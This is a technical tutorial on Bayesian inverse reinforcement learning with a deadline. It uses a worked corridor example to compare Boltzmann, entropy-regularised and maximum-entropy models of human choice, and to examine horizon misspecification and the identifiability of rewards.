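# Inferring a reward function from human demonstrations over a finite horizon, with uncertainty about the reward

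## What the robot sees and what it must infer

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from a record of what someone does. A reward function assigns a number to each state of a task, or to each state and action, and represents what the person wants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer writes the reward function and a program searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

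People often find it easier to show a task than to score it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car joining a congested motorway. A designer can reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but must then tune further rewards for keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind. Recordings of drivers making the same manoeuvre already exist. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning known to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is in Google Maps. A team fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

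In the Bayesian form of the problem, a robot or other learning program watches a person and assigns a probability to each reward function it considers, rather than fitting just one. The task ends after a fixed number of steps, like a game with a set number of moves. This deadline affects both what the person does and what the robot can infer from it.

### The task as a Markov decision process

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). In the finite-horizon version, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, it has five parts:

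- a set of states S, the situations the person can be in
- a set of actions A
- a horizon H, the number of steps after which the task ends
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s
- a reward function r(s, a).

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. In general, the transition probabilities and the reward can differ from step to step. A time-homogeneous reward is the same at every step, which is a natural assumption when the person's wishes do not change during the task, and it leaves the robot far fewer numbers to infer. Some authors define the reward on the state alone, or on the state, the action and the next state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the last form adds nothing for a fixed MDP,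 because one can average over the possible next states to get a function of state and action.

A policy gives the probability that the person chooses each action in each state. In a finite-horizon task, it is a sequence π_1, …, π_H with one rule for each step. Following a policy produces a trajectory s_1, a_1, …, s_H, a_H. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory, and D stands for all the demonstrations the robot has.

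The robot sees states and actions, and it usually knows the environment's transition probabilities. It never sees rewards or the human's policy, only some of the actions that policy produced.

In a small example, four cells, A, B, C and D, lie in a row. The person starts at B and takes three steps, so H = 3. At each step they go left, stay or go right, and moving into the wall at either end leaves them where they are. The outcome of each move is deterministic. Each step gives the reward of the cell they end in, and the robot considers three candidate reward functions.

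| Candidate | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| θ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| θ3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Under θ1 the person likes A, under θ2 they like D, and under θ3 they like both, but like D twice as much as A. A is one step from the start and D is two steps away.

### Backward induction

To judge whether an action makes sense under a candidate reward, the robot needs to know what the action leads to as well as what it pays at once. The Q-value Q_t(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s at step t and acting as well as possible from then on. Backward induction computes these values from the end of the task:

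Q_t(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ max over a′ of Q_{t+1}(s′, a′) ]

The expectation E is over the next state s′. No reward can be earned after step H, so Q_{H+1} is zero everywhere and Q_H(s, a) equals r(s, a). We then work backward, computing Q for each earlier step from Q for the step after it. After H rounds, the calculation is complete and exact.

Take θ3. With one step left, a person at A stays and earns 1, a person at B goes left and earns 1, and a person at C or D ends in D and earns 2. These are the best achievable totals with one step left. With two steps left, each action pays its own reward plus the best total available from the cell it leads to:

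| Best total under θ3 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step left | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 steps left | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Now the person is at B with all three steps left. Going left gives a reward of 1 and leads to A, where the remaining two steps are worth 2. Staying gives 0 and keeps the person at B, where two steps are worth 2. Going right gives 0 and leads to C, where two steps are worth 4. The Q-values are therefore 3 for left, 2 for stay and 4 for right. The same calculation gives the Q-values for the other candidates.

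| Q-values at B (left, stay, right) | 3 steps left | 2 steps left | 1 step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ1 | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| θ2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| θ3 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |

The bottom row shows why the best action depends on the number of steps left. A person whose reward stays fixed at θ3 should go right from B when three steps remain, may go either way when two remain, and should go left when one remains, because one step reaches A but not D. According to *Beyond Stationarity* (2023), optimal policies in finite-horizon problems are the same at every step only in trivial cases. A robot that ignored the number of steps left would see someone go right from B on one occasion and left on another, and would have to attribute one choice to error or a change of mind.

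The table also shows that the robot can learn little from what the person does at some moments. With one step left at B, θ1 and θ3 give identical Q-values, and under θ2 all three actions are worth zero, so they are equally sensible.

### Bayes' rule for rewards

The robot starts with a prior p(r), the probability it gives to each reward function before it has watched anyone. The likelihood p(D | r) is the probability that a person with reward r would have produced the demonstrations. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

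p(r | D) = p(D | r) p(r) / p(D), or p(r | D) ∝ p(D | r) p(r)

The denominator p(D) is the same for every r and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

For a single trajectory the likelihood is a product of three kinds of factor: the probability of the starting state, the probability of each action given the state and the step, and the probability of each transition. Only the action probabilities depend on what the person wants. Where the person started and how the environment responded to their moves are the same under every candidate reward, so those factors form a constant c, and c stands in the numerator and the denominator alike. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this step out, and what remains is

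p(r | D) ∝ p(r) × π_1(a_1 | s_1, r) × … × π_H(a_H | s_H, r)

with one such product for each demonstration.

The cancellation requires fixed transition probabilities. If the robot must also learn how the environment works, the transitions it observes are evidence about those probabilities, and their factors must stay in the calculation. Even when the factors cancel, the transition probabilities still matter because every Q-value, and therefore every action probability, depends on them. In a corridor where moving right usually failed, a person who wanted D might sensibly settle for A, so the robot would have to interpret a step to the left differently.

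The action probabilities depend on a model of how the person chooses, normally one in which better actions are more likely but mistakes happen. To illustrate the rule, this example uses a cruder model in which the person never errs and picks at random between equally good actions. The prior gives each candidate a probability of one third. The robot watches the person move right from B to C, right again to D, and then stay at D.

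Under θ1, the only optimal first move is left, so the demonstration has likelihood 0. Under θ2 and θ3, going right is the only optimal action on each of the first two steps. On the last step, staying in D and walking into the wall beside it give the same reward, so the person stays with probability 1/2. The demonstration therefore has likelihood 1/2 under both θ2 and θ3, and the posterior over θ1, θ2 and θ3 is 0, 1/2 and 1/2. The demonstration rules out θ1 but gives no evidence about whether the person also likes A. Repeating it a hundred times from the same start would not change the posterior.

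### Why one best guess is not enough

Many IRL methods return a single reward function. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) observe that this is generally true of the work that has reached real-world scale, including the Google Maps system. This concerns them because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations, and because demonstrations are limited, which adds further uncertainty.

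In the corridor example above, more data of the same kind would not help identify the reward. A constant reward is a more extreme case, because it makes every action optimal and therefore fits any demonstration. Having too little data is a separate problem. The task has twelve combinations of cell and steps left, and one demonstration visits only three of them. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a single action is weak evidence even at those three.

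A wrong guess can reduce the reward the robot earns once it acts. Suppose the robot settles on θ2 and takes over the task from cell A with three steps to go. It walks to D and arrives on the last step. If the person's reward is really θ3, the walk earns 2, while staying at A would have earned 3. If the robot instead settles on θ3, it stays at A, which earns 0 if the true reward is θ2, while walking to D would have earned 1. The demonstration supports both guesses equally. A robot that has kept the posterior still assigns probability 1/2 to each, which is a reason to ask before moving.

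### From Kalman to a posterior over rewards

Control theorists studied this question long before machine learning researchers did. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by observing optimal policies. According to *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020), he found a necessary and sufficient condition for a linear policy to be optimal in such a problem. Kalman worked with an infinite horizon. Early work by Bellman and Kalaba, and by Casti, used dynamic programming to derive equations for the cost function in finite-horizon problems, according to *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020). Economists separately began trying in the 1970s to recover people's preferences from their choices over time. Rawat and Rust argue that the two fields have since arrived at much the same mathematics.

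In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) posed to machine learning researchers the problem of determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal, then derives three algorithms, two of which need the entire policy as input. To select one reward function from the set, Ng and Russell chose the one that best separates the observed policy from other policies.

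In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir argued that the robot needs a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single answer. In their four-state example, the agent keeps returning to one state, from which it sometimes drifts on to two others. A high reward in any one of those three states would explain the behaviour. Treating the person's actions as evidence also means that the robot doesn't need a complete policy as input, the person doesn't have to be infallible, and the prior can include outside knowledge.

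### Discounting, and putting the clock into the state

Ramachandran and Amir worked with a task that never ends, and most later papers have done the same. Rawat and Rust describe infinite-horizon problems with rules that do not change over time as the dominant paradigm in reinforcement learning and in their branch of economics. To keep the total reward finite, these models multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Finite-horizon models typically leave out discounting, as *Variance Reduced Value Iteration and Faster Algorithms for Solving Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes, since the deadline already limits how far ahead the person needs to look.

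Discounting is a poor substitute for a deadline. Suppose the person has reward θ3 and the corridor never closes. From B, going left and staying at A is worth 1/(1 − γ), and going right to D and staying there is worth 2γ/(1 − γ). Right is better on every visit to B if γ is above one half, and no value of γ makes the person go right early and left late, as a deadline can. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator's policy does not change with time, and they use this assumption to write the likelihood as a product over single actions. The assumption does not hold for a person with a deadline.

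The fix is to include the time step in the state, so "the person is at B" becomes "the person is at B at step 1". *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats the finite-horizon MDP this way, as a special case on the expanded state space S × {1, …, H}. A policy on the expanded states can send the person right at step 1 and left at step 3 without itself changing over time. If the value of everything after the deadline is set to zero, a method built for endless tasks can run on these states. *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* (2021) uses this construction for the related problem of estimating how much reward a policy would earn, where the original method applies without modification.

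Adding the time step to the state produces up to H times as many states. The corridor's 4 states become 12, though a person who starts at B can reach only 8 of them. This growth matters for long tasks, and *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) remarks that using backward induction directly can be simpler.

An algorithm that infers a separate reward for every state will, on the expanded states, infer one for every cell at every step. In the corridor, that makes twelve unknown numbers, where a time-homogeneous reward has four, so whoever uses the construction has to constrain each cell's reward to be the same at every step. Theorems also need checking one at a time. Ramachandran and Amir, for instance, rely on the fact that no Q-value can exceed R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest possible reward, and without discounting that expression divides by zero. The matching limit for a task with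 a deadline is H × R_max, but anyone who substitutes it has to recheck the proof. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) avoids the conversion by defining the problem with a finite horizon from the start and proving its error bounds there.

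## Modelling how the human chooses actions

We have so far assumed that the person in the corridor example never errs. A single step left from B with three steps to go therefore gives θ1 all the probability, and no later action can make θ2 or θ3 possible again. If someone who wants D took that step by mistake, the robot would be permanently wrong about what they want. A usable likelihood makes better actions more probable but gives every action a nonzero probability. Several models of the person do this, and they can produce different posteriors from the same demonstration.

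### Boltzmann choice on optimal Q-values

Bajgar and colleagues assume a Boltzmann-rational person, who chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its optimal Q-value:

π_t(a | s) = exp(β Q_t(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_t(s, a′))

The sum is over all actions a′ available in the state. The rationality coefficient β ≥ 0 measures how reliably the person picks better actions. The Q-values at each step of a demonstration are those for the number of steps remaining.

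Suppose β = 1, the three candidates have equal priors, and the person goes left from B with three steps left. Under θ1 the Q-values for left, stay and right are 3, 2 and 1, so the probability of left is e³ / (e³ + e² + e) = 0.665. Under θ2 they are 0, 1 and 2, which gives 0.090. Under θ3 they are 3, 2 and 4, which gives 0.245. These three probabilities happen to add up to one, so they are also the posterior. θ3 still has a posterior probability of about a quarter because a person with that reward gets 3 out of a possible 4 by going left, while a person with θ2 gets 0 out of a possible 2.

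The sum in the denominator matters because it accounts for the actions the person turned down. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* says that Ramachandran and Amir's original posterior uses only the numerator, and describes this choice as ad hoc and probably the weakest point of their method. Without the denominator, the corridor posterior would be 0.488, 0.024 and 0.488. Left is worth 3 under both θ1 and θ3, and the robot would overlook that a person with θ3 had a better action available.

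Bajgar and colleagues also mention sparse-error models, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2014. In these models, the person acts rationally except for occasional deviations. In a simple version, the person takes the best action nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random from all three. Seeing the person go left then gives θ1, θ2 and θ3 posterior probabilities of 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. Small and large mistakes are equally likely in this version, so θ3 is no more probable than θ2. It suits slips such as pressing the wrong button, while Boltzmann choice suits a person who sometimes misjudges options of similar value. Neither model covers systematic errors, such as a habit of putting things off.

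### A person who allows for their own later mistakes

Boltzmann choice on optimal Q-values contains a slight inconsistency. The person compares actions as though they will act perfectly from the next step on, yet the model makes them err at that step too. The entropy-regularised policy removes the inconsistency by replacing the optimal values with "soft" ones:

Q_t(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V_{t+1}(s′)]

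V_t(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_t(s, a))

π_t(a | s) = exp(β (Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s)))

V_{H+1} is zero. Backward induction proceeds as usual, except that a log-sum-exp (the logarithm of a sum of exponentials) replaces the maximum over actions.

Cao and colleagues derive these formulas for a discounted infinite-horizon problem, writing λ for 1/β. In their model, the person maximises expected reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices. Entropy, −Σ π log π, is zero when the person always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. For a single choice, the exponential rule above maximises this sum, and the maximum is the log-sum-exp. The same derivation works one step at a time over a finite horizon.

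The log-sum-exp always exceeds the largest Q-value, by at most (1/β) times the logarithm of the number of actions. With one step left at A under θ1, going left into the wall and staying each earn 1 and going right earns 0, so the soft value is log(e + e + 1) = 1.86, compared with an optimal value of 1. With two steps left at A, the soft value is 3.68. Going left from B with three steps left earns 1 and leads to A with two steps left, so its soft Q-value is 1 + 3.68 = 4.68. The other entries are calculated the same way.

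| At B, 3 steps left, β = 1 | θ1 | θ2 | θ3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Q-values (left, stay, right) | 3, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 4 |
| Soft Q-values (left, stay, right) | 4.68, 3.23, 2.37 | 2.20, 2.37, 3.23 | 4.68, 3.45, 4.87 |
| Probability of left, Boltzmann | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| Probability of left, entropy-regularised | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.399 |
| Posterior after left, Boltzmann | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
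| Posterior after left, entropy-regularised | 0.556 | 0.148 | 0.296 |

The step left is weaker evidence for θ1 under the entropy-regularised model. The odds of θ1 against θ3 fall from 2.7 to 1.9, and against θ2 from 7.4 to 3.7. This is mainly because D is two steps away, so a person heading there must also get the next move right, and the soft values include the chance that they won't. Under θ3, the advantage of right over left shrinks from 1 to 0.19, so going left is no longer much of a mistake.

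Duplicate actions account for the rest of the difference. At A, going left into the wall and staying have the same result. The second copy of an action raises a log-sum-exp but doesn't change a maximum. If we remove the moves into the walls, the soft value of A with one step remaining under θ1 falls from 1.86 to log(e + 1) = 1.31. The probability of going left from B then falls under all three candidates, to 0.594, 0.154 and 0.287. The duplicates make going left more likely because a person who goes left reaches a wall with two steps remaining, compared with one step for a person who goes right. Without the duplicates, the posterior is 0.574, 0.149 and 0.277. The Boltzmann posterior at B does not change.

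Anyone using soft values should therefore merge actions that always have the same effect, unless the person experiences them as separate options. Boltzmann choice on optimal Q-values has the same weakness at the current step. With one step left at A under θ2, every action has value zero, but the model gives the person a 2/3 probability of staying at A because two of the three actions keep them there.

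### A distribution over whole trajectories

The maximum-entropy model that Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 assigns a probability to each complete trajectory τ instead of to each action:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β × total reward of τ) × Π P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The product at the end contains the transition probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues designed the model for a finite horizon without discounting and a reward that is a weighted sum of state features, such as the type of road a driver is on. Their distribution has the largest entropy of all those that match the average feature totals in the demonstrations, so it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond those totals.

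When the transitions are deterministic, this model and the entropy-regularised policy are the same. The soft Q-value of an action is then its reward plus the soft value of one known next state. If we multiply the entropy-regularised probabilities along a trajectory, each V_{t+1} that appears in a Q-value cancels the V_{t+1} subtracted at the next step. What remains is

exp(β × total reward of τ) / exp(β V_1(s_1))

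The denominator is the same for every trajectory from the same start, so this is the maximum-entropy distribution. We can check this in the corridor, where a person at B has 27 possible sequences of three actions. Under θ3, their exponentiated total rewards sum to 270.2, and the nine sequences that begin with left contribute 107.9, which gives the same probability of 0.399. The sum must be over sequences of actions, because summing over sequences of cells would merge the duplicates at the walls and give 0.287.

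The equality no longer holds when transitions are random. The entropy-regularised person values an uncertain next state at E[V], the average soft value over the possible next states. Summing over trajectories under the maximum-entropy model gives (1/β) log E[exp(βV)] instead, which is larger than E[V] whenever the value of the next state is uncertain. The maximum-entropy model makes high-reward trajectories more probable even when the high reward is due to luck, as if the person had some influence over the random transitions.

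Suppose one action always leads to a state where the rest of the task is worth 1, and another leads with equal chance to a state worth 2 or a state worth 0. With β = 1, the entropy-regularised person picks each action half the time. Under the maximum-entropy trajectory model, they pick the second action 61% of the time. A robot that used the trajectory model and saw the person pick each action half the time would conclude that the second action's outcomes were worth less to the person than they are.

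Cao and colleagues also criticise the trajectory model for tacitly assuming a myopic person who weighs only the immediate reward. The cancellation above shows that this criticism is wrong for deterministic tasks with a deadline. For example, a myopic person with reward θ2 would choose each of the three actions at B with probability 1/3, because no single step from B gives any reward, whereas under the trajectory model the person goes right with probability 0.561.

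One of the step-by-step models is usually the better choice in a task with random transitions. The entropy-regularised policy changes smoothly with the reward, which helps gradient-based methods, and much of the theory on what demonstrations can reveal assumes this policy. Boltzmann choice on optimal Q-values is less sensitive to how the designer lists the actions. The choice between these two models matters less when the person is reliable, because the log-sum-exp approaches the maximum as β grows.

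### The rationality coefficient and the scale of rewards

If β is zero, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses at random whatever the reward, and the posterior stays equal to the prior. The same holds for the entropy-regularised policy if every state offers the same number of actions, as in the corridor. As β grows, the person's chance of making a mistake approaches zero. If the person moves left from B with three steps remaining, the Boltzmann posterior for θ1, θ2 and θ3 is 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332 with β = 0.1, and 0.950, 0.002 and 0.047 with β = 3. A robot that sets β too high will draw firm conclusions from mistakes, and one that sets it too low will need many more demonstrations.

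Doubling every reward doubles every optimal Q-value, so halving β at the same time leaves the person's choice probabilities unchanged. The same is true with soft values. We can therefore infer only the product of β and the reward's scale from behaviour. For example, someone who goes right nine times in ten may care moderately about D and choose carefully, or may care more about D but choose less carefully.

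Scale can also affect the comparison between candidates. When the person goes right twice and then stays at D, the model of a person who never errs cannot separate θ2 from θ3. Boltzmann choice with β = 1 gives posterior probabilities of 0.014, 0.410 and 0.576 for θ1, θ2 and θ3, so it favours θ3 although the person has shown nothing about A. This happens because D is worth 2 under θ3 and only 1 under θ2, and a larger reward makes a flawless demonstration more likely. If θ2 also gave D a reward of 2, the posterior would be 0.010, 0.567 and 0.423, which favours θ2. A designer who lists a few candidate rewards therefore has to put them on comparable scales or include each at several scales.

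We can set β to 1 and let the size of the rewards vary. Alternatively, we can limit the size of the rewards and estimate β separately, for instance from a task in which the person's reward function is already known to the robot.

The robot can also infer β together with the reward. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* does this for discounted infinite-horizon tasks, using a gamma prior on β (a distribution over positive numbers). The paper tests this in simulation on random MDPs and on random mazes in which moves succeeded 70% of the time, averaging over 100 environments. The reward inferred by its main method led to policies that earned more reward than the demonstrator did, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. The method can treat some actions as errors, so it does not have to copy them. However, the simulated demonstrators followed the same Boltzmann rule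 that the method assumed, so the result does not show how well it would work with real people.

The robot learns β from how consistent the person is, so it needs more than one observation. Suppose β is either 1 or 3, with equal prior probability. After the person steps left from B with three steps remaining, both values are still equally likely, because the likelihoods of that step under the three candidate reward functions add up to one for any β. If the person starts again from B and goes left again, the probability that β = 3 rises to 0.64. If they go right instead, the probability that β = 1 rises to 0.85.

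### Evidence from people's judgments

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people interpret one another's movements as this kind of model predicts. Participants watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze. In the model, the alien receives a small negative reward for each move until it reaches its goal, and it chooses among moves by a Boltzmann rule with coefficient β. An observer who knows this can use Bayes' rule to infer the goal.

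In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 animations of an alien moving through a maze with three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien complete up to four journeys and then judged which of two paths it would take from a new starting point.

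Baker and colleagues compared models in which the alien has one fixed goal, might change its goal on the way, or might pass through a subgoal first. They also tested a simple heuristic based only on the alien's latest move. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, corrected for overfitting.

| Assumption | Goal during the journey | Goal at an earlier point | Predicting a new path |
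|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best model in each experiment fits people's ratings very closely. In the first experiment, the heuristic comes within 0.01 of it, since most paths make one goal fairly clear. Trials in which the alien walked around a wall with a gap in it are more telling. Its latest moves fitted goals A and B equally well, but the gap would have been a shortcut to B. The heuristic rated the two goals about equal, while people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, evidently because they considered what the alien could have done.

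These experiments measured how people explain behaviour, so they support the likelihood less strongly than a study of how people act would. The aliens followed paths that the experimenters had designed. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may navigate almost optimally, but acknowledge that human action may be irrational in many other situations. The experiments also compared assumptions about goals, not errors, so they cannot show whether Boltzmann choice is better than its alternatives.

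In the first experiment, the model with one fixed goal fitted people's ratings best with β = 0.5, and the model with changing goals fitted them best with β = 2. The fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as noise, so it fitted best when it assumed that the alien acted more randomly. Similarly, a robot whose candidate rewards omit what the person wants may conclude that the person is careless, so a low estimate of β is a reason to recheck the candidates.

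### How many steps ahead the person is looking

The aliens in these mazes had no deadline. When there is one, every likelihood above depends on the number of steps left, and the robot's figure for this is an assumption about the person as well as the task. The robot may know that three steps remain while the person thinks the next is the last, or simply doesn't plan beyond it. The posterior after a step left from B changes accordingly (Boltzmann choice, β = 1, equal priors):

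| Steps the person has in view | θ1 | θ2 | θ3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| 2 | 0.512 | 0.163 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.388 | 0.224 | 0.388 |

With one step left, θ1 and θ3 have the same Q-values at B, so seeing the person go left is not evidence for one over the other. All three likelihoods agree here because there is no later step to value differently. A robot that wrongly assumes three steps are left infers that the person passed up D, and favours θ1 over θ3 by 2.7 to 1. After ten such observations, the odds grow to about 22,000 to 1, even though the person's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either.

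Assuming the wrong horizon can still sometimes help. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a robot with few demonstrations often imitates an expert better if it assumes a shorter horizon than the expert's. They attribute this to overfitting, because when the robot assumes a long horizon, many explanations fit the few actions it has seen, and most of them predict the wrong actions in states it has not seen.

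Their theorem concerns discounted infinite-horizon problems. The expert has discount factor γ0, and the robot learns a reward from N observed actions using a smaller factor γ, which shortens its effective horizon. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value lost by following the robot's policy instead of the expert's is at most

[2 R_max / (1 − γ)²] × √( log(|S| |Π_γ| / δ) / 2N ) + R_max (γ0 − γ) / [(1 − γ0)(1 − γ)]

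Here R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that are optimal for some reward in the class they consider. The first term is the error from limited data, which grows with γ. The second is the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor, which falls to zero as γ approaches γ0, so an intermediate γ should do best. Xu and colleagues prove that |Π_γ| never decreases as γ rises. It is 1 when γ = 0 and, under mild conditions, reaches at least |S| (|A| − 1)^(|S| − 1) as γ approaches 1.

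This argument has three weaknesses. The count of one policy at γ = 0 assumes that, in each state, the same action has the highest immediate reward under every reward function in the class. If the reward function can vary freely, any deterministic policy can be optimal for a person who looks only one step ahead, so a short horizon does not limit which policies are possible. The bound is also very loose. With γ0 = 0.99, no policy can have a value above 100 R_max, yet at γ = 0.9 the second term alone is 90 R_max. Finally, the proof does not match the theorem, because the appendix to the preprint *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a data error that grows as √N, while the theorem states that it shrinks as 1/√N.

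The experiments by Xu and colleagues are better evidence. They used four types of grid task. Two had a few goal squares, on 10-by-10 and 15-by-15 grids. In the other two, both on 10-by-10 grids, the reward depended on nearby coloured objects. The expert had nine actions, with a 10% chance of a random move. One set of tests adapted Ng and Russell's linear-programming method, with a true discount factor of 0.99. The other adapted the maximum-entropy trajectory model, with a true horizon of 20 steps and no discounting, so the experiments also cover tasks with a deadline. Xu and colleagues scored each learned policy by counting the states in which its action differed from the expert's.

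The best assumed horizon was shorter than the true one in all four tasks, with both methods and every amount of data. With few demonstrations, errors usually fell as the assumed horizon lengthened, then rose sharply. The best assumed horizon was long when data were very scarce, shorter with a moderate amount, and longer again with more.

The robot can find a good horizon without knowing the true one. Xu and colleagues held back 20% of the observed actions, tried 20 discount factors on the rest, and kept the one that best predicted the held-back actions. Across ten random environments per task, this did almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

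Two features of the design favour short horizons. In the grids with goal squares, all the goals were worth the same and the expert headed for the nearest, so short-sighted and far-sighted planners would mostly agree. The corridor under θ3 is a harder case because the nearer reward is smaller. In the maximum-entropy tests, Xu and colleagues also generated new demonstrations for each assumed horizon, keeping the total number of observed states fixed. With 200 states, for example, a horizon of 20 would give ten starting points and a horizon of 5 would give forty, spread more evenly over the grid.

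The study also measured how well a single learned reward reproduced the demonstrated behaviour, not how accurate that reward was. A shorter horizon may reduce overfitting and still lead the robot to the wrong conclusion about what the person wants, as in the corridor example. A Bayesian robot has another protection against overfitting because it keeps every reward that fits the data and weights each by its prior.

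Xu and colleagues conclude that it is more natural to learn the horizon and the reward together. A Bayesian robot can do this by treating the horizon as another unknown with its own prior. It computes the likelihood of a whole demonstration for each possible horizon, then averages these likelihoods, weighted by the prior. If one step and three steps are equally likely in the corridor, a step left gives 0.499, 0.170 and 0.330 for θ1, θ2 and θ3, so the odds of θ1 against θ3 are about 1.5 to 1. The robot can revise these odds if it sees when the person stops.

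## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal about the reward

With unlimited demonstrations, the robot would learn the person's policy π_t(a | s), which is exactly how often they take each action, at each step, in every cell they can reach. It might still not know the reward, because different rewards can produce the same policy. Such rewards give every demonstration the same likelihood, so the odds between them stay at their prior values no matter how much data the robot sees. A reward is identifiable if unlimited demonstrations would determine it, usually up to an added constant.

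### Rewards that can change at every step

Suppose the person follows the entropy-regularised policy, π_t(a | s) = exp(β (Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))), where V_t is the soft value. Taking logarithms and writing out Q_t gives

r_t(s, a) = (1/β) log π_t(a | s) + V_t(s) − E[V_{t+1}(s′)]

The robot knows the policy but not the soft values, and Cao and colleagues show that the policy does not determine them. If we replace V with any function v_t(s) that is zero after the last step, the formula returns a reward that produces exactly the observed policy.

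We can check this by starting at the last step, where the formula gives r_H(s, a) = (1/β) log π_H(a | s) + v_H(s). The action probabilities add up to one, so the log-sum-exp over actions is v_H(s). The v_H we picked is therefore the soft value for this reward, and the reward yields the policy π_H. The same calculation works for each earlier step. In a discounted problem, γ multiplies the expectation. If the person receives a terminal reward for the final state, v must equal that reward after the last step.

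In the corridor, a reward that depends on the cell, action and step has 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 values. The policy supplies only 24 independent numbers, because the three action probabilities at each cell and step add up to one. The other 12 are the values of v, which we can choose freely.

The simplest choice is v = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward for each action (1/β) times the logarithm of its probability. A person with reward θ3 and β = 1 goes left, stays or goes right from B on the first step with probabilities 0.399, 0.117 and 0.484. The corresponding rewards are −0.92, −2.15 and −0.73. A person with these rewards would value each move for its own sake, not for where it led, but would behave just like someone with θ3.

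The two rewards lead to different predictions when the corridor changes. If we close a door between C and D, someone with θ3 goes left from B 75% of the time and right 7% of the time, while the reward built from v = 0 still gives 40% and 48%. Cao and colleagues give this as the reason for wanting the actual reward and not just one that reproduces the behaviour.

Economists also know of this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result for discounted problems jointly to Cao and colleagues and to a 2002 paper by the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar. Some methods choose one of the equivalent rewards by convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a normalisation that only one of them satisfies. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny,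 Naumov and colleagues (2025) pick one by least squares and state that this selects a representative without removing the ambiguity. In a Bayesian method, the prior determines how probability is distributed over the equivalent rewards.

### Potential shaping and the deadline

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a way of changing a reward without changing the best policy. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and potential shaping adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a path, the person gains each state's potential on entering it and loses it on leaving, so everything cancels except at the two ends:

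[Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_{H+1}) − Φ(s_H)] = Φ(s_{H+1}) − Φ(s_1)

The person's choices do not affect the starting state or its potential. In an endless discounted task, where the added term is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the discounted potential of later states approaches zero. With a deadline, the final state's potential still counts, so the person has a reason to finish in a state with high potential.

Suppose the reward is θ1, and we give D a potential of 1 and the other cells 0. The person now gains 1 for entering D and loses 1 for leaving it. At C with three steps left, they still do best by walking to A, which earns 2, while going to D and staying earns 1. At C with one step left, all moves are equally good under θ1 alone. Under the shaped reward, they step into D, because they gain 1 and have no steps left in which to leave and lose it.

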